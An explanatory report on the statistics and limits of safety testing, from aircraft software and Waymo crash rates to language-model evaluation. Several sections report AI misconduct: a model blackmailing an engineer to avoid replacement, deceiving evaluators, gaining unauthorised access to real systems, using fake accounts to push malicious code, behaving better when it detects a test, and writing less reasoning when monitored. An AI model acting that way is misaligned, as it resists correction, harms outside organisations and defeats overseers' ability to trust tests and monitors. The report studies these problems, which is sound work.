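| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance since 2024 | Local robustness, and checks after conversion |
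| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in December 2026 | Not settled until publication |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Can support the assurance argument |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | Robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Draft, returned to committee in 2025 | Complement to testing |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with a delay under negotiation in 2026 | Names no method |
| DO-333 | In use since 2011 | Replaces some tests of conventional software |

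Even if an applicant proves that a network is robust, EASA still requires a separate measurement of its performance on the test set.

### System cards for language models

Developers of language models usually report their tests in a system card when they release a model. A card typically gives benchmark scores, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the results of red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It often also covers dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and may include findings from outside evaluators.

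Unlike the detector's campaign, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) includes test results for a version that was not released. The outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because of how often it deceived people. Anthropic continued training and released a later version. Testing early versions gives a developer time to fix problems, but the results do not describe the model that people eventually use.

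The operational domain is also much wider, since users can ask a language model about almost anything. This makes an individual failure rate hard to interpret, as does the possibility that the model recognises a test. In one scenario Anthropic invented, Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and nobody has an operational profile that gives the frequency of similar situations in use.

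## How much does a passed test campaign show?

If the pedestrian detector misses no one in a test campaign, high miss rates become implausible, but the true rate may still be above zero. A campaign with more trials makes lower miss rates implausible too.

### The rule of three

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that a miss in one doesn't change the chance of a miss in another. The probability of n trials without a miss is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, the detector has a 90 percent chance of passing a campaign of 100 trials, so passing is weak evidence. With 2,995 trials, the chance is just under 5 percent.

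Engineers often treat a failure rate as excluded if it would produce such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. To find the limit for a given n, they solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

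| Failure rate to exclude | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 trials |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 trials |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million trials |
| 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years |

"95 percent confidence" means that a detector with a miss rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the miss rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit, because that also depends on how likely a low miss rate was before testing. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, and for 50 percent it becomes 0.7.

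The trials have to be independent. Twenty images of the same woman crossing the road don't count as twenty trials, because if the detector misses her in one image, it will probably miss her in the next. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the detector must not change after testing.

A campaign that permits no failures rejects many good systems. If the limit is one missed pedestrian in 1,000, a detector that misses one in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26 percent chance of missing at least one in 2,995 trials. If the team runs 2,995 trials in each of nine combinations of light, weather, distance and person, the same detector has about a 7 percent chance of getting through all nine without a miss.

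### Campaigns that find some failures

Most teams therefore plan for a few misses. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 4,740 trials if they allow one miss, 6,290 if they allow two and 7,750 if they allow three.

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a team plans 2,995 trials, sees one miss, extends the campaign to 4,740, sees another miss and extends it again to 6,290. Under this policy, a detector that misses exactly one pedestrian in 1,000 passes about 9 percent of the time, instead of the 5 percent expected if the number of trials were fixed.

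When a campaign has found failures, engineers can calculate a range for the failure rate with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose the detector misses three pedestrians in 10,000 trials. The best single estimate is 3 in 10,000, but other rates could easily have produced the same result. The upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is the rate at which three or fewer misses would occur just 2.5 percent of the time. If P(k) is the probability of exactly k misses, it is the value of p that solves

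P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) = 0.025.

The interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 misses in 10,000, so the detector meets the limit of 10. The lower end is the rate at which three or more misses would occur 2.5 percent of the time.

With four misses, the upper end would be 10.2, and the detector would fail. But if the team needs only an upper limit, it can put the whole 5 percent at that end. This lowers the limit to 9.2, and the detector would pass. Both calculations are legitimate, which is another reason to choose one before the trials.

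### One failure in a billion hours

A campaign of a few thousand trials is practical for the detector. Critical systems in civil aircraft must meet a much stricter requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not unreasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets the requirement has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

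In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate that a system fails at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy failing at that rate would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

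Engineers can estimate how many more bug fixes a program needs from how fast it has improved so far, but finding the remaining bugs can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli made such estimates with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. On that trend, each further fix would cut the rate by a factor of about four, and the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

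Even at modest levels of reliability, improvement slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault.

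### Prior evidence and faster tests

Assessors of aircraft software consider more than test results. The developers may have a good record, and they may have proved parts of the program correct. With Bayesian statistics, assessors can use this prior evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then update these probabilities as test results arrive.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much this helps. For an observer who starts with no useful prior evidence, after a failure-free test of t₀ hours, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

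t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. Engineers with strong prior evidence might already give it an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In the simplest version of the model, 1,000 clean hours would raise that million to only 1,001,000. Nearly all their confidence comes from what they believed before the test, so they need good reasons for that belief.

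A developer's record rarely provides enough evidence that the next system will be adequate. If a method has produced n adequate systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one will be adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has about an 8 percent chance of being inadequate.

Another reply is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli agree that this works for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would take about 1.3 years. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so the same testing would take at least 1.14 million years.

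Computers have since become much faster. A thousand computers, each simulating flights at a thousand times real speed, could get through three billion hours in about four months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective, accepts that such long simulated tests are now feasible, but says that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the test oracle are completely trustworthy. A test of any length will not show how the software handles a kind of turbulence that the simulator never produces.

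Engineers have also tried to avoid the problem by having three teams write separate versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Butler and Finelli add that showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are.

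Littlewood and Strigini see more promise in estimating the probability that a program has no faults at all. If engineers have good grounds to put this probability at 90 percent, the program has at least a 90 percent chance of never failing, however long it runs. A proof can support such a claim for a small program with an exact specification. The claim would be false for the pedestrian detector, since its engineers expect it to miss some people.

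Littlewood and Strigini reject the numerical limits that other writers have attributed to them, because no single limit applies to all software. The reliability that developers can feasibly claim depends on the system and on how much they can spend on tests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that where they can, a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

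Designers can also rely less on a single program. British guidance for nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands can support that figure, and any further reliability has to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

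Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing any improvement at 95 percent confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most, and counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

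Such a large difference over so many miles is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison depends on some assumptions. For example, Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 75 percent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found large reductions over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They had 64 crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 64 crashes is about 49 to 82, or a reduction of 59 to 75 percent if the human rate is known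 exactly. The results ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The evidence is weaker for more serious crashes. For any type of crash, the rule of three gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a crash of that type to show that it has them no more often than human drivers do.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
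|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury, in Waymo's cities | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death, in Waymo's cities | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death, all US roads in 2013 | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Its figures work out to three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The detector in the earlier example also missed three cases, so the same interval applies. A true average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes would mean a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. This is strong evidence too, although Waymo leaves out cases whose police reports it has not yet obtained.

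Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, as the company itself says, and it does not publish a separate count of them. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet would therefore need to have no deaths over that distance to show that it was no worse than average, and even then the evidence would be only just sufficient. The national rate is also the wrong comparison, because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's figures cover only city streets.

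A car with far fewer serious crashes will plausibly have fewer fatal ones too, but this assumes that the two kinds of crash have similar causes for software and for people. To get more direct evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like these can test software in fatal situations even though such situations are rare. But every scene came from a crash between human drivers, so the tests can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

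The mileage also doesn't show how safe the cars would be elsewhere. None of the cities gets much snow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS study did not cover freeways, which account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The newspaper adds that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by 82 percent as well, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

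Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) quotes Strigini, who agrees with RAND's conclusion and points out that the calculation assumes the system and its use do not change. But Waymo's total combines many software releases, partly because splitting it by release would leave too few crashes to compare. A new release starts with no miles of its own. A developer with a large fleet can soon check that a release has not made ordinary injury crashes as common as among human drivers, but a change in the rate of fatal crashes could go unnoticed for years.

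### Proved lower bounds for language models

Testers of language models face the same problem with rare harmful answers. Because the software chooses each token at random, even a single prompt has a probability p of producing a harmful answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) try to bound p in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*.

Testers can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by generating many answers, counting the harmful ones and calculating the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval. If none of n answers is harmful, the interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. The upper limit is 3.7/n rather than 3/n because the interval splits the 5 percent error probability between its two ends. When testers find no harmful answers, they get the same interval whether the model can never give one or gives one in ten million, so they can't tell which is true.

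The team's alternative is to search the tree of possible answers, where each branch adds one token. Once an answer contains something harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful too, so it adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring it. Like the sums in Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier BEAVER, this total is a proved lower bound, because it includes only the harmful answers found so far. It can only rise as the search continues.

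The tree is far too large to explore completely, so the program has to choose promising branches. The team gave it 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the same prompt, and it calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups. It then favoured branches where the activity pointed in the harmful direction and the probability was high. If this guide is poor, the search finds less, but the bound is still correct.

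In tests with four prompts and ten settings for each, sampling always gave a lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful answer. The tree search gave a positive bound in 38 of the 40 cases, though usually an extremely small one. When asked for the ingredients of an explosive, the small model Llama 3.2 3B had at least a 6 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer at one setting. If a million people sent that prompt at that setting, there would be at least a 45 percent chance that one or more of them got such an answer. In another experiment, the search found an odd first token that ordinary sampling would almost never have found, and after that token the model gave a harmful answer.

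A positive lower bound proves the model is not perfectly safe, but doesn't show that the model is safe enough. For the explosives prompt, the upper limit still came from sampling and was about 5 percent, nearly 100,000 times the lower bound. Each test generated only about 1,000 tokens in total, and more sampling would lower the upper limit.

Each bound also holds only for one exact prompt, one set of sampling settings and one oracle. At the lowest temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often, the bound for the explosives prompt was more than a trillion times smaller. The oracle was a list of three chemical names, so it would count a warning that mentioned one of them as harmful and miss a dangerous answer that used other words. Nazeri and colleagues hope to extend the method from single prompts to whole distributions of prompts.

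### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Other researchers already work with distributions of prompts, but their methods give no guarantee. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a small model will produce a particular token on random inputs, when the token is too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. It compares two approaches. Extrapolation fits a distribution to the scores the model gives the token on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often the token would get the highest score. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favored them.

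Suppose a search makes certain inputs a million times more common in testing than in normal use. Each time one of these inputs produces the rare output, the tester counts it as one millionth of a failure. If 100 of 1,000 sampled inputs produce the output, and all 100 have this weight, the estimated failure rate is 100/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in ten million. Ordinary sampling would need tens of millions of inputs to measure such a rate.

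Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's tests. On two small models, its two versions had average error scores between 2.2 and 3.3. The better extrapolation method scored 3.8 and 4.9, and a constant guess scored 6.5 and 6.9. But importance sampling can badly underestimate the risk if the search misses a whole group of inputs that lead to failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how the risk grows when a model goes from a small test to millions of users. They estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability among many more prompts.

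In a simplified example, suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The probability of a harmful answer is above one in 100 million for 100 of them, above one in a million for ten, and above one in 10,000 for one. Each time the number of prompts falls tenfold, the probability threshold rises a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about one in 100. The tester might see no harmful answers from the 1,000 prompts and still predict that they will soon appear in use.

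The prediction fails if the pattern changes beyond the tested range, or if users send kinds of prompts missing from the test set. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to extrapolating trends in software reliability. Jones and colleagues suggest testing how well the assumed distribution fits, adding uncertainty estimates, and updating the prediction as real queries arrive.

Nazeri and colleagues summarise two other methods, which focus on the randomness of the answers. Zhao and colleagues (2024) train a predictor of harmfulness and use it to steer the sampling towards harmful answers. Angell and colleagues (2026) sample from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers more often, and correct for the difference in probability. This needs fewer samples, but the result is still an estimate. If the released model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does,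 the estimate may be far too low, and the sample may not reveal the error.

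## When does behaviour under test fail to predict behaviour in use?

If the pedestrian detector misses nobody in 2,995 trials, its engineers can put the miss rate below 1 in 1,000. This holds only if the trials resemble the streets where the car will drive, the test oracle identifies every miss, and nobody changes the detector afterwards. The engineers can't check these assumptions from the calculation, and each has failed in practice. Capable language models add another difficulty because they may detect that they are being tested.

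### The same model at another hospital

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and the inputs it receives in use. Some of the best measurements of it come from medicine, where researchers can run a model from one hospital on patient records from another.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay et al., 2025) reviews 572 studies of models that predict which intensive-care patients will get worse. The usual score for such a model, AUROC, is the probability that it rates a random patient who gets worse above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. At new hospitals, the score fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases. A model that drops from 0.85 to 0.813 loses about a tenth of its advantage over guessing. The largest drop was 0.391,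 and a few models improved. Only 84 of the studies included a test at another hospital, so the loss is unknown for most of these models.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, found a much larger drop. Their model classifies the edge of a mass in a mammogram, which helps show whether the mass is cancer. It scored 0.95 (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.00) at Duke University, where the training images came from. It scored 0.63 on images from Emory University and 0.70 on images from the company iCAD, although the iCAD test covered only one type of edge. The Duke interval accounted for chance variation in drawing 78 test images from Duke's patients, but not for a change of hospital.

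Two other networks trained on the same images lost about as much. The test sets were small, but the upper end of the Emory interval was only 0.75. The model's answers still depended mainly on the mass rather than the tissue around it, so checking which pixels mattered would not have revealed the problem.

A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of mistake has become more common. *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, trained one network on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 79.5 percent. The network still found 99.4 percent of pneumonia cases, but it also diagnosed pneumonia in four out of ten healthy X-rays. It ranked the images well by likelihood of pneumonia, so a different threshold might recover much of the lost accuracy. A skin cancer network from the same study made a more dangerous kind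 of mistake, missing more cancers. It found 45.2 percent of melanomas in images from Vienna, where its training data came from, but 18.6 percent in images from Barcelona.

A model's failure rate can rise in use even if it is no worse in any one condition, because the conditions it handles badly can be more common than they were in the test. The detector that missed 0.2 percent of pedestrians overall, but 10 percent of those in strong glare, would miss about 1.1 percent in a town where glare affects 10 percent of pedestrians instead of the 1 percent in the test. Engineers who have measured the miss rate with and without glare can predict this before the car goes there. They can't do the same for snow if they have never tested the detector in it.

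### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers usually publish the questions, and other people copy them into web pages, discussions and new data sets. Developers then collect text from the web to train the next language model. Unless they find and remove every copy, the model trains on questions it will later be tested on, a problem called contamination.

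Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that test questions are likely to leak into training data even when developers act in good faith. Many benchmarks reuse questions from older benchmarks or from school and university exams, which makes earlier exposure more likely. Even without a leak, a benchmark becomes a less reliable predictor of behaviour in use if researchers keep choosing the training methods that score best on it.

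Making a test larger doesn't reduce the error caused by contamination. If a model can solve 60 percent of a type of problem and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, its expected score is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent. A million questions with the same share memorised would give the same wrong score with a very narrow confidence interval.

Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely cause of such drops and recommend keeping some questions secret so that researchers can test later models on unseen questions.

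### Benchmarks that measure something else

A model may answer every question honestly and still get a misleading score if the questions measure something other than what the benchmark's name suggests. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
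| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned ideas with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Some benchmark designers used whatever questions were easily available. Questions from an exam that forbids calculators, for example, use numbers that are easy to handle, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. A benchmark may be valid even if its designers offer no evidence of validity, but a buyer can't tell from the score alone. The review left out tests that companies had not published at these conferences.

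Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. But the accuracy score from BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

A new model may score higher than its predecessor on BBQ, a bias benchmark, because it reasons better, even if it is no less biased. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias in recent commercial releases.

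Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. This could mean that some of the benchmarks are poor or that "safety" covers several unrelated qualities.

### Oracles that make mistakes

The relabelling of KITTI showed that human labellers can leave out many objects. Tests of language models often have no fixed list of right answers, so developers use another language model to grade the responses, and this grader makes mistakes too.

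Bean and colleagues measured such mistakes in their own review. They used GPT-4o mini to pick out relevant articles and compared its choices with human judgements on a sample of 50. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its selections that were right with the share of relevant articles it selected, was 84 percent. If the two shares were equal, about one in six of its selections was wrong and it missed about one in six relevant articles. People then checked the remaining 522 articles and removed 77, partly because they applied a further criterion. The human judgements were also imperfect. Agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

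An oracle that overlooks failures weakens the rule of three. If it overlooks a share a of them, then n trials with no recorded failure show only that the failure rate is below about

3 / ((1 − a) × n).

With 2,995 trials and an oracle that overlooks half of all misses, the limit for the detector doubles to 2 in 1,000. Wrongly reported misses do less harm, because the engineers will check each one and find the mistake. They are much less likely to recheck the thousands of trials recorded as passes. The formula assumes that the oracle overlooks every kind of failure equally often. If the oracle never recognises one kind, no number of trials will set a limit on its rate.

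Separate tests can also agree merely because they share a grader. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks graded by a language model with those that use multiple choice or exact matching. They could predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked models better from whether both used a language model as grader than from whether both were meant to measure the same thing. Five benchmarks graded by a language model may therefore provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

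Cheating causes a different error, because a model that cheats may give the right answer without solving the problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect attempts to cheat in its capability tests. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower limits, since the monitor may miss some attempts.

### A system that changes after the test

Outside evaluators often test a language model before its developer has finished training it, as happened with Opus 4. In November, the independent evaluator METR (2026) published findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September and came from an early snapshot of the model.

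Versions of a model can differ a lot even when they share a name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in 2023 that the March version of GPT-4 identified prime numbers with 84 percent accuracy, and the June version with 51 percent on the same questions. A company that tested its product in March and was still using "GPT-4" in June would have had valid test results for a version it no longer used.

### Models that notice the test

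The detector gives the same boxes for an image whether it comes from a test set or from the street. A language model's input often contains clues to where it came from, such as implausible data from a tool, and the model can use these clues like any other information.

In December 2026, AISI published findings on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

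At the same rate, the model would have considered the possibility of a test in 2,880 of 3,000 clean runs. If that thought changes its behaviour and rarely occurs in use, only the other 120 runs resemble use. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 1,000. More runs of the same kind would lower this limit very slowly, since only one in 25 would count.

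The 96 percent figure alone doesn't establish this pessimistic case. A model can consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and act no differently. The figure would also matter less if the model considered the same question in most real conversations, because the tests would then resemble use in this respect. To know how far to discount the test, one would need to know how often the model considers the question in real use and how much suspecting a test changes its behaviour.

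There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported experiments in which making a model less aware of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and making it more aware reduced it. A test that the model recognises would therefore make it appear safer than it is. These results don't show how large the effect is for another model.

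For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs of the effect in the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audits, a grader judged that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The 43 percent also isn't comparable with AISI's 96 percent, which measures whether the subject came up at all, not whether it influenced the model's choices.

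An improvement between models is hard to interpret for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on a security incident. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement, and the scores alone are compatible with both explanations.

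### Real systems taken for simulations

Models have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

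In a separate case, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access to test its cyber abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 10 to 36 percent. It applies only to this test, run with the public version's safeguards switched off, and does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

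A model's belief that nothing in a test is real excuses its bad behaviour there only if the model can tell what is real. A person who robs a bank in a video game isn't more likely to rob a real one, but that person can tell the difference. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test as a simulation, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was acting against were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

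Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A model that behaves badly while believing it is in a simulation may hold the same belief when the situation is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test, however, is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic drew a similar lesson about its own assessments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

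### Getting evidence from closer to use

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to test on data from the place of use. A hospital can test a new model on its past patients' records before doctors rely on it. The studies of intensive care and mammography did essentially this, and found drops in performance that tests at the original site had missed.

Developers of language models can do something similar by giving a new model copies of real requests and examining its answers without sending them to anyone. Real requests should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think this matters. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. These simple classifiers, which calculate a weighted sum of a network's internal values, could separate test prompts from prompts in real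 use, and they correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. Replaying requests works less well for a model that acts over many steps because, like recorded street images, a recorded website or user can't respond to what the model does.

Staged release exposes a new model to real use while limiting the damage. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and the model fails badly on 1 in 100,000, a full release would cause about 100 failures on the first day. Using the model for only 1 percent of requests would cause about one. The developer would have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day and a 95 percent chance within three days. A failure a thousand times rarer would probably go unseen for years at 1 percent of requests.

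The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Anthropic gives the public Fable 5.1 and lets only vetted people and organisations use Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. This reduces the opportunities for misuse, but the model's good behaviour with vetted users might not predict how it would behave with everyone else.

Staged release depends on monitoring, because it only helps if somebody notices the failures. Anthropic's experience shows how difficult noticing them can be. It used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed the set that contained the fourth incident. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

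According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found AI agents write noticeably less of it when told a monitor is present. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

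Probes of a model's internal activity, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, can detect that the model represents a situation as a test even if its reasoning never mentions one. They can't show that this representation affects the model's behaviour, since a network can represent many things that have no effect on its answer. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the relevant activity, repeat the test and compare the results. If the model then behaves worse, awareness of the test is a plausible explanation for why it behaved better before, but the intervention may also have disturbed something else that the model needs to behave well.

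## Can proof and testing be combined in one system?

Engineers can build a system with proved properties around a learned model that nobody has proved correct. A small program can check each answer the model gives before anyone uses it, or a simple controller can take over when the model's next action might be dangerous. For small networks, engineers can also prove a narrow property of the model and use it in a proof about the whole system. Tests have to cover what the proof does not, such as how useful the model is and whether the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

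### A learned model proposes and a checker decides

Some of a constraint solver's choices, such as which variable and value to try first, affect only its speed, so a neural network can make them. Depending on how well the network is trained, the search might take seconds or years, but the network cannot make the solver return a wrong rota or wrongly report that none exists. The developers only need to measure running times to decide whether the network is worth using.

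Propagation is different because if a network decided which values to remove, a single mistake could discard the only valid rota. The solver would therefore need a proof of each removal.

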